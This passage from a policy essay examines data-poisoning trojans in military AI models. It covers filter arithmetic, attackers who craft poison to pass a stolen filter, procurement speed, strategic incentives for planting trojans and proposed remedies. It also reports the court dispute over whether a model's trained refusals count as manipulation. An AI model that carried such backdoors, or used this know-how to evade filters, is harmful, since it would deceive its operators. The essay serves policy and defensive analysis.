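### Whether better filters would solve the problem

If present checks miss trojans, a government could wait for companies to improve them. Banerjee and Aarne use a calculation about data filters to argue that even excellent ones would leave a gap. They imagine a model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned text. They assume, from the experiment by Souly and colleagues, that 250 poisoned documents must get through, at 1,150 tokens each:

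250 × 1,150 = 287,500 poisoned tokens must survive

287,500 ÷ 0.001 = 287.5 million poisoned tokens must go in

287.5 million ÷ 100 trillion ≈ 0.00029 per cent of the training text

That is a tiny share, but it amounts to 250,000 documents, a thousand times as many as the attacker would need without the filter, so a good filter is worth having.

The calculation may understate the difficulty of the attack, because it assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model nearly 400 times as large as any in the experiment. It may also overstate the difficulty, because it assumes that the filter catches poisoned documents at random, whereas an attacker who had stolen a copy of the filter could publish only documents that pass it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to guard their filters as closely as their data. They add that a filter strict enough to catch 99.9 per cent of poisoned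 documents would probably also remove a good deal of harmless text and make the model worse.

Reese and colleagues are more pessimistic about large language models, which they say represent a "security crisis". Microsoft's later results on language models with fixed planted outputs suggest that this view is too pessimistic about simple trojans, but it still seems fair for trojans whose triggers depend on meaning or context.

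### Why companies may protect too little

Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, said in 2019 that less than 1 per cent of AI research and development funding went to AI security, according to C4ISRNET's *The 3 major security threats to AI* (2019). This figure is sometimes misquoted as a share of all AI spending. It predates the boom in language models, and no comparable recent figure seems to be public.

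Even if security receives a small share of research spending, that would not prove a shortage. If total research spending rose from $100 million to $1 billion while security research rose from $1 million to $5 million, security's share would halve even though its funding had grown fivefold. Matheny made a better argument about timing, comparing AI with ordinary computer systems, whose owners are still adding protection against weaknesses that designers built in during the 1980s.

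Companies have reasons to protect their models, but they will tend to spend less on security than an army that relies on those models would want. Banerjee and Aarne write that a developer who found a stubborn trojan might have to restart training, which would be "financially catastrophic", and they acknowledge that an integrity failure would hurt a company's reputation. But the company doesn't suffer the consequences of a lost battle. Buyers also can't easily tell a well-protected model from a badly protected one, so they will hesitate to pay extra for protection. And security measures slow researchers down, so a company that adopts them alone may fall behind its competitors.

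The Pentagon could correct part of this by paying more for models with auditable training records, which would be simpler than regulation. But the department would have to choose suppliers partly on security, and its current strategy puts speed first.

### The argument from speed

In the January strategy, Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he does not define alignment. AI researchers usually use the word to mean that a system does what its designers or users intend, and an enemy's trojan would be an odd example of misalignment in that sense.

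The orders make the ability to deliver new models within 30 days of release a "primary procurement criterion". They list authorizations to operate, test and evaluation, and certification among the "blockers" that officials must remove where they inhibit rapid fielding. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Seven leading projects, including AI agents for planning and carrying out attacks, must report each month on how fast they deploy.

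The public text mentions security only in passing. One project is to produce a guide to the "rapid and secure" development of office agents, the department will help set technical standards for secure data centres, and officials must follow security guidelines when they release data. The text does not order anyone to look for data poisoning, tampering or trojans. A classified annex may include more on security, and existing laws still apply. The board cannot waive a statute, so the testing duties that Congress wrote into law are safer than those that exist only as department policy.

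The monthly measures may matter more than the language about risk. A project leader who holds back a model for a week to scan it will report a slower deployment, and the strategy has no measure that credits a leader for problems the scan finds.

Hegseth still has a serious argument for speed. A defensive system that arrives late can't protect anyone, and soldiers who use a tool early find faults that laboratories miss. Speed also improves security once somebody has found a flaw, as the late software correction for the Patriot at Dhahran showed. The strategy makes quick fixes easier by requiring modular designs, so that the department can replace one component without the main contractor's help. If a drone's vision model contained a trojan, the Army could replace the model without replacing the drone.

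A rough calculation shows when a delay is worthwhile. Let *B* be the benefit lost for each month of delay, *d* the length of the delay in months, *p* the chance that the system contains a trojan the enemy will use, *c* the chance that the test catches it, and *L* the loss it would cause. Delaying for the test makes sense if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *B* × *d*

Suppose a new air-defence system would save ten lives a month, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it contains a trojan that would kill 1,000 people. A test that catches half of such trojans would save five lives on average. Hegseth would be right to skip the test if it delayed the system by two months, because the delay would lose 20 lives, but he should wait if it took only a week, which would lose just over two.

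The length of the delay matters as much as the size of the danger. Testing delays adoption most when it starts after everything else has finished, when each service repeats the same work, or when testers have to negotiate for the weights at the last minute. A buyer who secures access to the weights in the contract can run scans while soldiers train on the system, which brings the delay, *d*, close to zero. Testing can also speed up adoption when it resolves doubts that are holding people back. A commander who doesn't trust a classifier may leave it switched off, however quickly the department delivered it. If a trojan were found in one fielded drone, the Army might ground every drone with the same model until testers could show which ones were safe.

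### Chinese doubts and mutual vulnerability

Hegseth calls military AI a race, so it matters whether China is moving as fast as he fears. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on military AI. He found that Chinese defence experts worried about shortages of good military data, weak testing, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. American officials have expressed the same worries, sometimes in nearly the same words.

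These articles show what some specialists thought, not what the Chinese army is doing. The writers may have exaggerated the problems to win funding, and an army can field a system its own experts distrust. Still, the articles weaken the claim that China will certainly rush ahead while the United States stops to test.

If both sides have models they can't fully check, each might hesitate to rely on them for its most dangerous decisions. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a modest precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Fear of trojans would give both governments another selfish reason to keep that agreement.

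Mutual vulnerability to trojans is unlikely to deter attacks in the way nuclear weapons are meant to, because a threat deters only if the other side knows about it. A government can reveal its missiles and still have them, but if it revealed a trojan, the other side would remove the affected model, so it has to keep the trojan secret. Inspectors would also struggle to verify a treaty banning trojans, because trojans are so hard to find.

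Trojans may even encourage a first strike. A government that expects its trojan to vanish with the next update has a reason to use it early in a crisis. Poisoned public text could also end up in the government's own models, since developers in both countries collect much of the same material, though it could choose a trigger that only the enemy's systems would meet. Although doubt about its own AI seems to make a government more restrained, confidence in a trojan planted in the enemy's AI seems to make it less so.

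### What each remedy would buy

Banerjee and Aarne put no price on their proposals, so the costs in this table are rough judgements.

| Remedy | Claim it answers | Likely cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government red teams | Adversaries have access; checks may miss an attack | Moderate: scarce specialists and copies of training systems | Shows that an attack is possible, not whether one has happened |
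| Provenance records | Checks may miss an attack | Low for file checksums, very high for a full training history | Can faithfully record data that was poisoned on arrival |
| Information-sharing centre | Markets protect too little | Low: staff and legal protection | Companies can share only what they have noticed |
| Research programmes | Checks may miss an attack; markets protect too little | Moderate, with uncertain results | May take years and still leave harder trojans undetected |
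| Supplier bans | Adversaries have access | Cheap to order, costly if good suppliers are lost | Does little about poisoned public data or recruited insiders |

Banerjee and Aarne base their proposal for red teams on Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team attacked American networks with publicly available tools. The exercise exposed such poor defences that it eventually led to the creation of US Cyber Command. Banerjee and Aarne propose that intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies while private specialists try to poison models. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year the exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. The poisoning team would work on copies of the training systems, which is less realistic but safer, because an attack on a real training run could waste millions of dollars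 in computing.

Provenance records vary most in cost. The full version that Banerjee and Aarne describe would keep the weights and other details from every training step. For a model with 671 billion weights, at two bytes each, one copy takes about 1.3 terabytes. If training took 100,000 steps, the weights alone would fill about 134,000 terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne admit storage would be a major bottleneck. A developer could instead save occasional copies and a log of who changed the data. An auditor could not replay the whole process from these records, but an investigator could use them to answer many of their first questions.

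An information-sharing centre would let companies and intelligence agencies warn each other about attacks. The White House's AI Action Plan already called for one to serve infrastructure operators that use AI. Banerjee and Aarne want to include the companies that build the models. They also want to give those companies explicit legal protection, because competitors who discuss data poisoning might otherwise break antitrust law.

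The research they propose would start with three programme managers, responsible for detecting compromised models, securing infrastructure and developing AI control. For scale, DARPA's three publicly reported SABER contracts total about $12.6 million. Banerjee and Aarne's highest security level is meant to withstand an operation with 1,000 people and a budget of close to $1 billion. Few suppliers could afford to develop defences against such an operation, though a government can afford to fund research into them.

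Cheap records and contract clauses that give access to model weights seem to be the best things to spend money on first, because they also help with accidents. Red teams and research come next. Bans are justified where a hostile government can give a supplier orders, but every ban leaves the department dependent on fewer companies. Banerjee and Aarne recommend buying from several developers, partly so that staff can use one company's model to check another's.

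### Hidden compromise or stated limits

In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, an American company, as a supply-chain risk, although their dispute was over limits the company had stated openly. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer with models on classified government networks. It would not allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the department demanded access for every lawful use. On 3 March Hegseth found that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The department then ordered Claude's removal from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in defence work.

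The department holds that a military supplier must not decide which lawful missions its product will support. The January strategy had already ordered officials to add "any lawful use" terms to AI contracts. In a television interview on 20 November, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that Anthropic is a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Thayer (2026) supports the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier with this kind of control creates operational uncertainty.

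Anthropic says in its court petition of 13 October that it had agreed to drop every restriction except the two on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The company argues that the department punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety and misused a law aimed at hostile foreign actors. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the military must make operational decisions. He says that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, so the limit on lethal autonomous warfare is partly about the risk of malfunction.

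The courts have disagreed, partly because the department relied on two laws with different definitions. One law applies only if there is a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that this definition did not cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. She also found unlawful retaliation and saw no stated basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

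The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, applies even when no adversary is involved. According to the National Law Review, it covers the risk that anyone might sabotage a product, add a harmful function to it, take data from it, or "otherwise manipulate" how it is designed or works. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under this law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of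 restrictions" as this kind of risk, ABC News reports.

That ruling leaves the exclusion in force. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

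The majority's definition makes some practical sense. If software refuses an order in the middle of an operation, the commander has lost the use of it, whatever the supplier's motive. Stated limits can also have unexpected effects, because a developer trains them into the model's weights and nobody can tell from the weights exactly where the limits begin. A model meant to refuse only mass surveillance might also refuse a legitimate search for one suspect. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court cited cases in which Claude had refused government tasks, though Anthropic later resolved them.

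However, the definition is a poor test for hidden compromise because it barely distinguishes one AI supplier from another. The law firm reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude once it was in service. The court relied instead on the facts that the company had trained the model, as every AI supplier does, and could in theory send updates, as most do.

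A stated limit and a trojan also call for different responses. Before signing a contract, a buyer can read the limit and test it by giving the model the forbidden task and confirming that it refuses. If the limit is unacceptable, the buyer can choose another supplier, and nobody disputes that the Pentagon may do so. The buyer can't do any of this with a trojan, because he doesn't know it is there. Banerjee and Aarne define an integrity breach as a secret or unauthorised change. A restriction that the supplier announces and builds into its own product is neither secret nor unauthorised, and is closer to an availability problem.

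Treating objectionable terms of use like suspected tampering could also make trojans and malfunctions harder to find. Buyers need suppliers to tell them where a model is unreliable, and a company that expects to be excluded for saying so has a reason to keep quiet. The department could avoid this by using separate labels. A contractor told to remove a model because of suspected tampering should recheck all the code the model has written, but if the reason is the model's terms of use, the contractor only needs a different supplier.
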